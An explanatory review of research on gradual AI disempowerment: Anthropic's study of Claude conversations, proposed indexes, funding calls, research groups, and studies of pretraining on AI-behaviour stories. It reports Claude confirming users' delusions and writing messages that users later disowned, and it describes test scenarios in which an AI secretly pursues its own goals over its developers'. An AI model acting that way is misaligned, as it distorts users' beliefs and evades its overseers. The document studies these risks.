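Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might tell her that the land is scrub when endangered species live there, which distorts her beliefs. It might press her to rank jobs above wildlife against her own values, which distorts her value judgement. Or she might be short of time and send the council an AI-written comment that misstates her position, which distorts her action but leaves her beliefs and values intact.

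The definition is deliberately narrow. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment, so someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars isn't disempowered for that reason. Even a prisoner can be situationally empowered if he understands his position and acts on his own values.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could distort a person's beliefs, judgements or actions. They compare this to seeing a doctor. Doctors control prescriptions and explain illnesses, which creates the potential for harm, but most patients are not harmed.

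To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little relevance, such as ordinary coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of distortion. For beliefs, an AI failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, and an AI confirming a delusion is severe. Opus also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. All four were associated with higher rates of potential distortion.

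Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

If a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved like Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs. The rates for beliefs and actions are hard to compare because their thresholds differ. A conversation is rated severe for beliefs if the chatbot confirms one delusion, but it is rated severe for actions only if the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life, which a single conversation seldom reveals.

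### How far to trust the rates

The researchers compared Opus's ratings of 50 conversations with a human's. The two matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. That is respectable for such a subjective task, but severe cases are so rare that even small errors matter. One reader of the LessWrong post *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* suspected that the false positive rate alone might exceed the rate of severe cases.

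Many of the severe cases could be classification errors. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to just 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, and the study found about 1,140 in total. A check on 50 conversations would probably miss an error that rare. In one known mistake, the classifier flagged users who made Claude call *them* master, though it was supposed to flag users who treat Claude as their master. The initial filter also missed cases. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential for distortion.

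The differences between topics are large enough that they would remain even with a fair amount of error. The potential for distortion was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

### What people asked for, and how they rated it

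Claude rarely pushed users toward disempowerment. When beliefs became distorted, a user typically asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did so ("CONFIRMED"), and the user then developed a more elaborate version. Some users came to believe that relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In cases involving actions, users asked what to say and Claude wrote the whole message. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic texts, including the emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

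Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some people who had sent Claude's messages to a partner or relative came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message have little reason to return and tell the chatbot.

The data on users' opinions came from a different sample of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got higher approval than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to have taken an action that didn't fit their values, which was often inferred from their saying they regretted it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations.

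The comparison with the average may be flawed, because approval of all conversations rose from 76% to 84% over the period while conversations with potential for distortion became more common. Pooling the months would make these conversations look popular even if users in any given month had no preference for them. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic, but they don't mention a check by month.

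The trend is also hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase took months, and a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or better models may have given them fewer bugs to complain about. If 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 complaints about bugs then disappear, the worrying share doubles from 2% to 4%. The researchers also found increases within the riskiest topics, so a shift between topics can't be the whole explanation.

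They also tested whether a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training would reward disempowering ones. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The distinction can be fine. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five asks the AI to decide what to do next. Both answers say to eat something and then go back to the report. The one that gives plain orders counts as disempowering, while the one that ends by asking what sounds more doable does not. The scoring model gave the plain orders a higher score. Many people in the user's position would also prefer them, and it is hard to see what influence over their lives they would lose.

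### From one conversation to a society

Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to the societal argument through competition. They expect people to lose work to teams of humans and AI assistants before they lose it to AI working alone. These teams might be faster, but their members might accept so much from the AI that the results no longer express what people working without it would have valued. If such teams outcompete others, important work would drift away from human values while humans still hold the jobs. This intermediate stage is plausible, but the study has no data on teams or on competition between them, so it can't show that the stage has begun.

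They also say that societal disempowerment could happen with or without situational disempowerment. For example, one of the clerks whose firm replaced its accounts department might ask Claude about her redundancy terms, get an accurate answer, think about what matters to her and write her own letter of protest. Her conversation would score "none" on every scale, but she would still have lost her means of putting pressure on the firm. The sample wouldn't include the system that replaced her, because it isn't a consumer chat.

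A rate per conversation also doesn't measure whether the errors push people in the same direction. If 76,000 people a day come away with the same false belief about one candidate, it could decide an election, whereas 76,000 different delusions might have almost no effect on the result. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the step from individual to institutional effects as an open research question and calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people keep.

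### An index, a dashboard and a framework

The Gradual Disempowerment Index that Deger Turan and others were building in August 2025 was meant to measure society directly. Duvenaud told Wiblin that this was hard because testing a claim such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" requires defining what it means for a group to want something, and then working out what would have happened if it had wanted something else.

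The index does not seem to have appeared. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that Turan runs, listed three indexes in July 2026. They cover the spread of AI through society, readiness for AGI in 2030, and threats to democracy in the United States.

Turan's group might have had in mind something like the democracy index. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes it as a collection of 153 forecasting questions, including one where the forecast chance of a party keeping an opponent off a state ballot in 2026 was 3.5%. The index rises when such probabilities rise. Anyone can inspect the questions, and no single expert controls the answers. A disempowerment index could work the same way, with questions such as whether a government will let AI rule on benefit appeals without human review. But the method only adds up forecasts of events, so somebody still has to decide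 which events mean that people have lost influence, which is the difficulty Duvenaud described.

The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* has three key indicators and a feed of recent news. Its stated purpose is to collect metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. These metrics are useful, but they do not measure how much control people have. For example, a hospital where AI reads every scan has given AI a great deal of influence, yet its patients may have more control over their treatment than before because they get the results in an hour.

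The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed by academics, would instead measure the power that groups of people have over one another. It starts with four groups: universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. For each pair, it would record the resources one group has, the means by which it uses them, which of the other group's actions it can affect, how much it changes the likelihood of those actions, and the costs to each side. For instance, a government's power over an AI company might rest on its authority to make law, and the index would record how much more likely the company is to test its models because of a law. Since power runs in both directions, four groups have twelve such relationships. With six entries for each, the index requires 72 assessments, and more if the technology sector is divided into individual firms.

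The index's designers have published its framework with illustrations but no scores. A framework is the first of ten steps in the OECD's handbook for building an index. The designers recommend choosing indicators through repeated, anonymous surveys of experts. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups.

Such an index could detect a few companies pulling ahead of everyone else. It is less suited to gradual disempowerment, because AI systems are not among the groups it compares. If ministers and chief executives all began approving whatever their AI advisers recommended, the balance of power between governments and companies might not change. The coalition counts that Moon and Boudreaux propose would not detect this shift either, because people would still cast the deciding votes.

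### When AI writes everyone's code

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, argues against using figures on AI adoption to measure disempowerment. These figures are much easier to get than direct measurements, but they don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. In its example, everybody uses AI to write all of their code. People wouldn't necessarily have lost any important kind of influence, and many would be glad of the help.

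One programmer might run a small shop and use AI to build a stock system she could never afford to commission. Another might be one of two people left from a team of ten, who spend their days approving code they don't have time to understand. AI writes 100% of the code in both cases, so that share doesn't distinguish them. Sharma and colleagues' study wouldn't either, because it filters out technical work of this kind. A LessWrong reader asked why the researchers considered coding help benign. Their definition supplies an answer for individual users, because code seldom distorts anybody's values, but not for the societal argument, in which losing a role in production is a main way of losing influence.

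More detailed usage data helps only a little. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study its data through a tool that hides individual conversations. A Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations it examined, but also that they set the direction in nearly three quarters and usually adapted what Claude produced. Both findings can be true of the second programmer, who directs Claude all day but had no say in the size of his team.

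The LessWrong post suggests several ways to interpret adoption figures better:

- **Ask people.** Researchers could interview those who use AI in a particular job. Anthropic did this with its own engineers and researchers, combining usage data with interviews and a survey in which employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work. Such interviews can reveal whether people feel in charge. They would be less help with distorted beliefs, since the users who adopted false beliefs in the Claude study were happy with their conversations.
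- **Test whether people can predict the system.** An artist who can carry out a particular vision has more power over the result than one who types prompts and picks the best of what comes back. One commenter compared a piano, which lets people compose music they could never have worked out with their voice alone.
- **Send overseers bad decisions.** As with officials who seldom override an AI, this would expose rubber-stamping. Another commenter pointed out that it misses failures caused by the institution. An official may spot the mistake and do nothing because admitting it would create a legal liability.
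- **Use a formal measure of power.** Researchers could calculate how well a person is able to achieve a range of goals. The post warns that having options isn't enough, since a remote control for the whole universe is little use to somebody who doesn't know what the buttons do.

A formal measure has the advantage that it can move in either direction. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, the disempowerment of a person at time *t* is

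*Dis*(*t*) = *V*(alone) − *V*(with AI, *t*)

where the first term is how well the person could have achieved their original goals without the AI, and the second is how well they can expect to achieve them with it. If somebody would have reached 60 on some scale alone and reaches 80 with a good adviser, the result is −20, so they are better off. But suppose they have come to rely on the adviser so heavily that their own choices could now guarantee them only 30. The index would still be −20. The model therefore also tracks what people can secure for themselves. It leaves out the possibility that the AI changes their goals.

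Another problem is that a society's average score can rise while most people lose power. If one person's power goes from 50 to 200 and nine others fall from 50 to 40, the average rises from 50 to 56. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and combines individual scores in a way that heavily penalises inequality. The size of that penalty is a moral choice that data cannot settle. The metric is also meant as a goal for AI systems, but according to the LessWrong post, measures of this kind may be unsuitable for that use.

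### A test that people could pass

An indicator that can only get worse as AI spreads can't test whether AI disempowers people. A better one would measure whether people can still change the decisions that matter to them, regardless of how much AI anyone uses.

Suppose a city's housing office wrongly rejects some applications, and researchers give half of the applicants, chosen at random, an AI adviser to help them appeal. If 20% of the wrong decisions are overturned without the adviser and 45% with it, AI has increased the applicants' influence. If the office then brings in its own AI to answer appeals and the share overturned falls to 10% for everybody, their influence has fallen even though AI use has risen again. At least for individual applicants, random assignment supplies the comparison that Duvenaud found hard to define.

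Collective influence is harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign public opinion to countries. Political scientists instead compare public opinion with policy, which is an imperfect substitute. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans wanted on 1,779 policy questions with what the government did. Once they accounted for the wishes of the rich and of organised interests, they found that average citizens had little influence. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing, so the informative cases are those where they disagree. A similar study for AI could track issues on which most voters disagree with AI companies and record how often the law follows the voters. That share could rise, for example if AI helped voters to organise. Researchers should also compare it with its level before AI, which was already low by Gilens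 and Page's account.

People who can successfully challenge decisions today may not be able to do so in the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines effective human agency as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The housing test covers only the ability to challenge decisions. Researchers could test revision by having the elected council vote to change one of the rules that the office's AI applies, then measuring how long the decisions take to change. They could also switch the AI off for a week and see whether the staff can still run the office. If they can't, the applicants' success on appeal depends on a system that the council may no longer be able to give up.

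## Funders, research groups and the size of the effort

Repeating such tests every year would require funding for a permanent staff. In 2026 Longview Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises donors and makes grants on their behalf, offered a large amount of money for work on a related but different problem. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited work on the risk that AI lets a small group gain lasting control over everyone else's lives.

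### The Longview call

Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals for projects that showed results. A typical grant would therefore total between $50,000 and $3 million. The call gave no total budget. It also offered individuals career funding, usually for about three months, to help them move into the field.

The application form was short, with 300 words for the project itself, but Longview told applicants that proposals should not "merely aim to marginally advance the literature or have meetings". Much of the work since January 2025, including the three workshops, would probably not meet that standard. Longview did list workshops among the field-building projects it might fund, so a meeting could qualify if it brought new people into the subject.

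Longview also wanted useful results within months. A trial that gives some applicants an AI adviser for their housing appeals could produce these in time, but probably not work on a theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other's goals, which Douglas thought would need a new subfield. ACS Research, the group behind the original disempowerment paper, warns job applicants that some of its topics lack good feedback loops.

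The career funding addresses a complaint from the San Diego workshop, where one attendee thought the discussion was vague mainly because nobody works on the subject as their job. A professor could use the money to buy time off from teaching, and an economist could use it to study taxation after AGI. Three months is enough for somebody to find out whether they want to do this work, but a university or research group would still have to create a post for them afterwards. Longview was open to funding a few people for 6 to 12 months.

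Applications closed on 2 July 2026. In late November, Longview's page for the call listed no awards, and none seem to have been announced elsewhere. Longview planned to assess proposals as they arrived, so it may have made grants without publicising them. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the funding on offer has reached researchers or what they are doing with it.

It is also unclear whose money this is. Longview sometimes arranges for donors to pay a grantee directly and sometimes pays from funds it manages, such as its Frontier AI Fund. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave Longview just under $16 million in general support in October 2024. That grant helped cover the running costs of Longview, which issued the call, but it doesn't show that Coefficient paid for the call.

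### Rule by a few and rule by nobody

If AI did most of a country's work and taxes on AI companies funded its government, citizens could lose their influence in two ways. Five executives could rule the country by directing the AI systems and using them to draft the laws and command the army. Or the executives could stop deciding anything themselves and approve whatever their AI advisers recommend, because their companies' share prices fall whenever they refuse.

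*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, treats extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment as heavily overlapping but not identical problems. Gradual disempowerment includes futures in which AI systems hold the power and, in the extreme case, no human has any. Power concentration always leaves some people in control, and it includes sudden, deliberate acts such as a coup carried out with military AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the guide, describes the research on gradual disempowerment as some of the best work on power concentration so far, but says in *New 80k problem profile* that it covers only part of what could happen.

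Power grabs and gradual disempowerment overlap because both can start when AI replaces people in institutions. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and judges to cooperate, and some may refuse. Longview worries that AI will remove this protection by doing their jobs, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues say about institutions that no longer need people. Longview also worries about leaders who keep the best AI for themselves, and about models trained to serve one person above the law. Unlike gradual disempowerment, these dangers require somebody who wants power.

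A remedy for one problem may therefore do little for the other. If an auditor proves that a model has no secret loyalty to its developer, that rules out one route to a coup, but a firm can still use the model to replace its accounts department. The table applies this reasoning to Longview's twelve priority areas. Longview does not sort its areas this way, so the judgements in the right-hand column are inferences from the two definitions.

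| Priority area | Would it also help against gradual disempowerment? |
|---|---|
| Foundational research | Yes. It includes new institutions and positive visions of the future. |
| Situation monitoring | Partly. It would track how governments really use AI, as well as secret deals. |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Little. Systems without hidden aims can still displace people. |
| Policies of leading AI companies | Little. The examples mostly concern what companies supply to governments and how they prevent tampering. |
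| Law-following AI | Little. Replacing workers is usually legal. |
| Oversight of AI in government | Yes. Courts and legislatures would keep some ability to challenge decisions. |
| Autonomous weapons | Partly. Armies that need fewer people weaken citizens, but the call concentrates on chains of command. |
| Mass surveillance | Partly. People need some privacy to organise. |
| Political economy | Yes. It covers falling wages and governments that no longer depend on taxpayers. |
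| AI tools for citizens | Yes. It includes public deliberation and faithful AI delegates. |
| Computing power in democracies | Little, and it could add to the pressure to compete. |
| Field-building | Yes, if the people it brings in work on both problems. |

Political economy is the closest match, since Longview refers there to an "intelligence resource curse", the same comparison with oil states that Kulveit and colleagues had made. Even here, Longview wanted applicants to focus on power concentration instead of AI safety or inequality in general. An applicant who wanted to study a society that nobody controls would have had to explain how the work relates to control by a few people.

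The aims could conflict over computing power. Spreading data centres across several democracies makes it harder for one country to dominate the rest. But Longview also wants those democracies to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals, and such a race gives every country a reason to automate faster. 80,000 Hours points out a similar difficulty with government oversight, which can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials.

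The guide adds that publishing detailed accounts of how a small group could take over might give someone ideas, so it advises most people to keep the risk in mind and leave direct work to those with good judgement and a suitable background. That advice may be sensible for research on coups, but there is less reason to follow it in research on gradual disempowerment, where there may be no plotter to inform. Anyone who treats the two as a single problem may apply the advice to both.

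### What the research groups have produced

None of the best-known groups began as a response to the January 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. ACS Research (the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group), hosted by Charles University in Prague, has the strongest connection to the paper because it led the work. The group was already running in 2023, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme, listed $243,500 for its general support. Since the paper, ACS has advertised for a Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow, who could work on economic models, theory or history. It offered contracts of one to two years and salaries of $80,000 to $300,000 for this and two other kinds of post, both on the psychology of AI models. The advertisement shows that ACS had created a full-time post on gradual disempowerment, but not how many people it hired.

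Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, took up power concentration as part of a wider programme. According to its *About us* page, it has 13 staff, nine of them researchers, and gets its funding from private individuals. Its *Careers* page lists AI-enabled coups as one of its four main subjects so far, along with the speed of AI progress, the challenges that follow from it, and the case for improving the future as well as avoiding disaster. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar wrote its report on coups. One employee works on applying the research, for example by helping AI companies develop audits for secret loyalties and helping think tanks draft legislation.

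Forethought also offered outsiders seed funding, introductions to funders and advice through its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which was open to people who wanted to reduce the risk of power concentration, even if they had no concrete idea yet. Gradual disempowerment is not one of Forethought's four subjects, and some of its researchers have reservations about the argument.

Only Forethought appears on both of 80,000 Hours' lists of organisations for power concentration and gradual disempowerment, which shows how separate the two fields still are. For power concentration, 80,000 Hours names six organisations that have done research or taken an interest: Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. Its profile of gradual disempowerment suggests four places to work: ACS, Forethought,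 Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities.

The Meaning Alignment Institute also predates the debate; it ran its moral graph trial in 2023. It has since helped write the full-stack paper and secured funding for its work on market intermediaries. The Full Stack Alignment Task Force has set out a research plan for the wider programme. Both groups work on problems related to disempowerment but start from a different diagnosis.

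The Windfall Trust works on the loss of wages, one consequence of the problem. Its contribution to the debate has been Yelizarova's case for a global dividend and her San Diego talk on the subject.

The newest of these organisations is the Anthropic Institute, which the AI company Anthropic set up in early 2026 to study and report on how powerful AI affects society. Led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, it combined three existing teams, which test the limits of the company's models, study how people use them, and track their effects on jobs. Anton Korinek, the economist who had spoken in San Diego a few months earlier, took leave from the University of Virginia to lead research on how transformative AI could change the nature of economic activity. Another founding hire, Matt Botvinick, leads work on AI and the rule of law.

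Although neither subject is called gradual disempowerment, both are central to it because paid work and the courts are two ways people can defend their interests. The Institute can use information that only the builders of leading AI systems have. But its parent company, Anthropic, earns money when customers hand work to Claude, so the Institute's findings on displaced workers will be most convincing if outsiders can check them. Anthropic has promised candid reporting and said the Institute will engage with workers and industries facing displacement.

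### Five people, a few dozen, a thousand

Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of five full-time people work on the research agenda that includes full-stack alignment. The estimate, made in 2025 or later, is not a count of the Meaning Alignment Institute's employees. The agenda's listed outputs include a theory of appropriate behaviour by Joel Leibo and 13 co-authors and a study of how people decide who should get a kidney. More than 30 researchers put their names to the full-stack programme, so most of them must have spent most of their time on other work.

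In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on power concentration at a handful of organisations, and fewer who did so full-time. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at probably around 1,000, which is 25 times as many if "a few dozen" means 40. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for gradual disempowerment alone. It would be hard to make, because a political scientist studying oil states might be doing highly relevant work without having heard of the term.

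Funding is similarly uneven. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the £30 million (roughly $40 million) Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. That sum could employ the five people in Shallow Review's estimate for about 25 years at $300,000 a year each, the top of the ACS salary range. The comparison is crude because alignment experiments also need a great deal of computing power, but better accounting would not close the gap.

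The gap may widen further. In 2026 members of the institute's alignment team joined researchers from the alignment group Timaeus to found a nonprofit, Resolution. They hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution will study how to be confident, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will be aligned, whereas the disempowerment argument is about what happens after someone has solved that problem.

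### Money offered and money granted

Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes an earlier call for grant proposals, issued in 2024 and worth up to $4 million. It funded 13 projects, at an average of at most about $308,000 each. The call came before the disempowerment paper, so it can't have been a response to that paper. It seems to be the $4 million round that 80,000 Hours described in September 2025 as the only public one it knew of, though 80,000 Hours added that more money was available privately.

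Several of the 13 projects investigate companies or governments. The news organisations CalMatters and The Markup planned to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and another team set out to build an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian. Formation Research's plan to forecast how power structures might become permanently fixed is the closest to the disempowerment argument. The Future of Life Institute had warned of a future with no human in charge, and discouraged projects that would shift power from people to AI systems. Its account of the grants describes planned work and does not include individual amounts or results.

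Other funders support related work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who was on the draft programme for San Diego, among that year's twelve evaluators, so at least one person choosing projects knew the disempowerment argument well. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, gives the total for AI as about $29 million, but this covers AI projects of every kind, so treating it as funding for work on disempowerment would overstate the fund's contribution.

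Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced a grant specifically for gradual disempowerment, although 80,000 Hours recommends Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, as a place to work on the problem. Coefficient Giving does fund groups with an interest in power concentration. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports a $36 million grant in November 2025 to Redwood Research, which mainly studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. That grant was nine times the maximum the Future of Life Institute had offered for all 13 of its projects combined.

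Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, funds work on AI's effects on labour, civil rights and government, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Its grants include $500,000 each for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Much of this work could help people keep some influence, but the funders describe existing or newly emerging harms and do not assume that AI will do nearly all work. The OpenAI Foundation has far more to spend, on subjects such as resilience to AI, curing diseases and helping civil society use AI. It does not mention power concentration or disempowerment in its account of those plans.

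The table separates promises from payments.

| Funder | Sum | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview | $100,000 to $2 million a year per typical project | Offered in 2026, no awards announced by late November | Power concentration |
| Future of Life Institute | Up to $4 million in total | Allocated to 13 projects | Power concentration |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million | Allocated in 2025 | AI projects of all kinds |
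| Coefficient Giving | $36 million | Granted in November 2025 | Redwood Research |
| UK AI Security Institute | £30 million | Research programme | Alignment |
| Humanity AI | More than $18 million | Granted | AI and the public good |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Goal announced in March 2026 for the following year | Resilience, health and civil society |

None of these sums is a published grant that names gradual disempowerment as its purpose. Some of the work did have funding, since ACS could offer salaries and the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute supported the Vancouver workshop. Anthropic's study of disempowerment in Claude conversations also used the company's data and models. But much of the work was funded through general support, university posts and company research budgets, with no separate figure for this problem.

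Much more money may come from Anthropic, which has said it will commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), an AFP report published by Asharq Al-Awsat, puts the stake at around $100 billion if the company reaches a valuation of $2 trillion. One ten-thousandth of that would be $10 million, two and a half times the Future of Life Institute's entire call. However, like officials of a state that runs on AI profits, researchers paid from such a fund would depend for their income on an AI company's success rather than on the people whose influence they were trying to protect.

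## How alignment researchers responded to the programmes

Around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, so even a small share of their time would add a lot to research on disempowerment. Some of them contributed ideas, mostly in workshop talks. Others argued about which projects deserve effort, and a few explained why they would leave the subject to other people. Most have said nothing in public, which may be because they disagree, are busy, or have not read the proposals.

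### Can goodness compete?

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most developed contribution. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) is a longer version of the keynote he gave in Vancouver.

Carlsmith concedes that people will not be able to compete as workers, because machines will eventually do almost every job better and more cheaply. He thinks anyone counting on a lasting demand for human priests and poets has not faced this. But he separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' love decides what the work is for. AIs might likewise do all the work while human values direct it. The outcome then depends on whether having those values puts anyone at a disadvantage.

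Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra time and resources needed to get an AI to pursue the intended goal, such as six months of additional testing while a careless rival goes ahead. Carlsmith points out that the values themselves can also be a competitive disadvantage. If two firms have no trouble getting their AIs to follow instructions perfectly, but only one forbids its AI to deceive customers, that firm may lose sales. Carlsmith thinks disadvantages like this most clearly explain why gradual disempowerment is still frightening even if technical alignment succeeds.

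Carlsmith then distinguishes two situations that he thinks people often confuse. In an arms race, both countries would prefer smaller arsenals, so a treaty they could trust would benefit both. He is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible, which is also the hope behind Krier's AI delegates. In the other situation, one competitor likes things as they are, so an agreement is much harder to reach.

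Many people expect good values to survive even then because they accept what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their competitors. If so, a person trying to fill the universe with happiness and a machine trying to fill it with paperclips would gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they use them. The suggestion that people can keep pace with AIs by owning index funds rests on the same assumption.

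Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. The paperclip machine would sign a treaty against this because it could use the galaxy to make paperclips, but a locust would have no reason to sign. Even a small advantage in growth could be decisive. If locusts grew 1% more than their rivals in every round of expansion, they would be twice as large after 70 rounds and about a thousand times as large after 700.

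Less exotic competitors could also have an advantage. They might be willing to lie, spend nothing on protecting human bodies, or act without asking whether they are making a moral mistake. These cases are closer to the disempowerment argument. A firm that keeps its clerks out of loyalty has a cost that a less loyal rival avoids, and the rival won't agree to keep its own clerks unless somebody pays it or forces it to.

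The usual answer is to restrict competition, for example by prohibiting the creation of locusts or limiting military growth. Carlsmith also finds this frightening, because a government strong enough to enforce such limits could become a tyranny or stop all progress. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures would require a lot of restriction. An audience member said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, and Carlsmith replied that the true view is sometimes a bit boring.

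One reader objected that defenders have about an 80% chance of having the advantage in space. Whoever reached a star first could then hold it with few resources, so ignoring locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. This objection works well for distant galaxies but is less reassuring about Earth, where people could lose their position through prices, taxes and votes without anybody attacking them.

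Carlsmith admitted that the locust, his hypothetical competitor, is "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose whichever competitor would be hardest for agents with good values to beat. Real competition might never produce it. His talk identifies an assumption that several of the programmes depend on, but gives no evidence of how often that assumption fails.

### Moral fables for AI

In a six-minute talk, Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, suggested flooding the internet with high-quality examples of AIs acting on good values, according to Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so later models might learn to behave like the AIs in the examples. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that Steinhardt compared this to giving children moral fables.

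*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the idea so far. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model was also trained on millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of its training text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. Another model was trained on similar documents in which the AI acts badly.

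The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
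|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The model had seen an average of about 2,800 good examples for each question in the first set, so it could have learned those answers, but it did just as well on the second set, whose questions it had not been trained on. After the researchers trained the models further to act as chat assistants and told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the good examples still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Most of the benefit remained when the examples came only in the last tenth of the initial training.

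But choosing the right answer from two is much easier than behaving well during a long task. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews later work on documents added at this late stage and describes the evidence as mixed. In one study, documents based on a constitution improved how models behaved as agents, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear when researchers trained the models to reason, and realistic tasks showed no clear benefit. A third found weaker effects when a model had to resist active pressure.

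AI developers are better placed to carry out Steinhardt's proposal than volunteers who post stories online. For good examples to make up 1% of the training data, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 150 billion tokens of them, or roughly 20 times the text of English Wikipedia. A developer can generate these with AI and add them directly to the training data, but volunteers cannot know whether a developer's filters will keep what they write.

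Tice and colleagues concentrated on dangers such as deception and power-seeking. A model that scored perfectly on their questions could still contribute to gradual disempowerment, for example by replacing a firm's accounting clerks. A test closer to the disempowerment argument might involve training models on stories in which an AI warns a minister that nobody is checking its advice any more, then seeing whether the models give similar warnings.

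### A typical future and a shared morality

Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, was due to speak in Berkeley on "A typical, reasonably-good future". Only the talk's title seems to be public, in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*.

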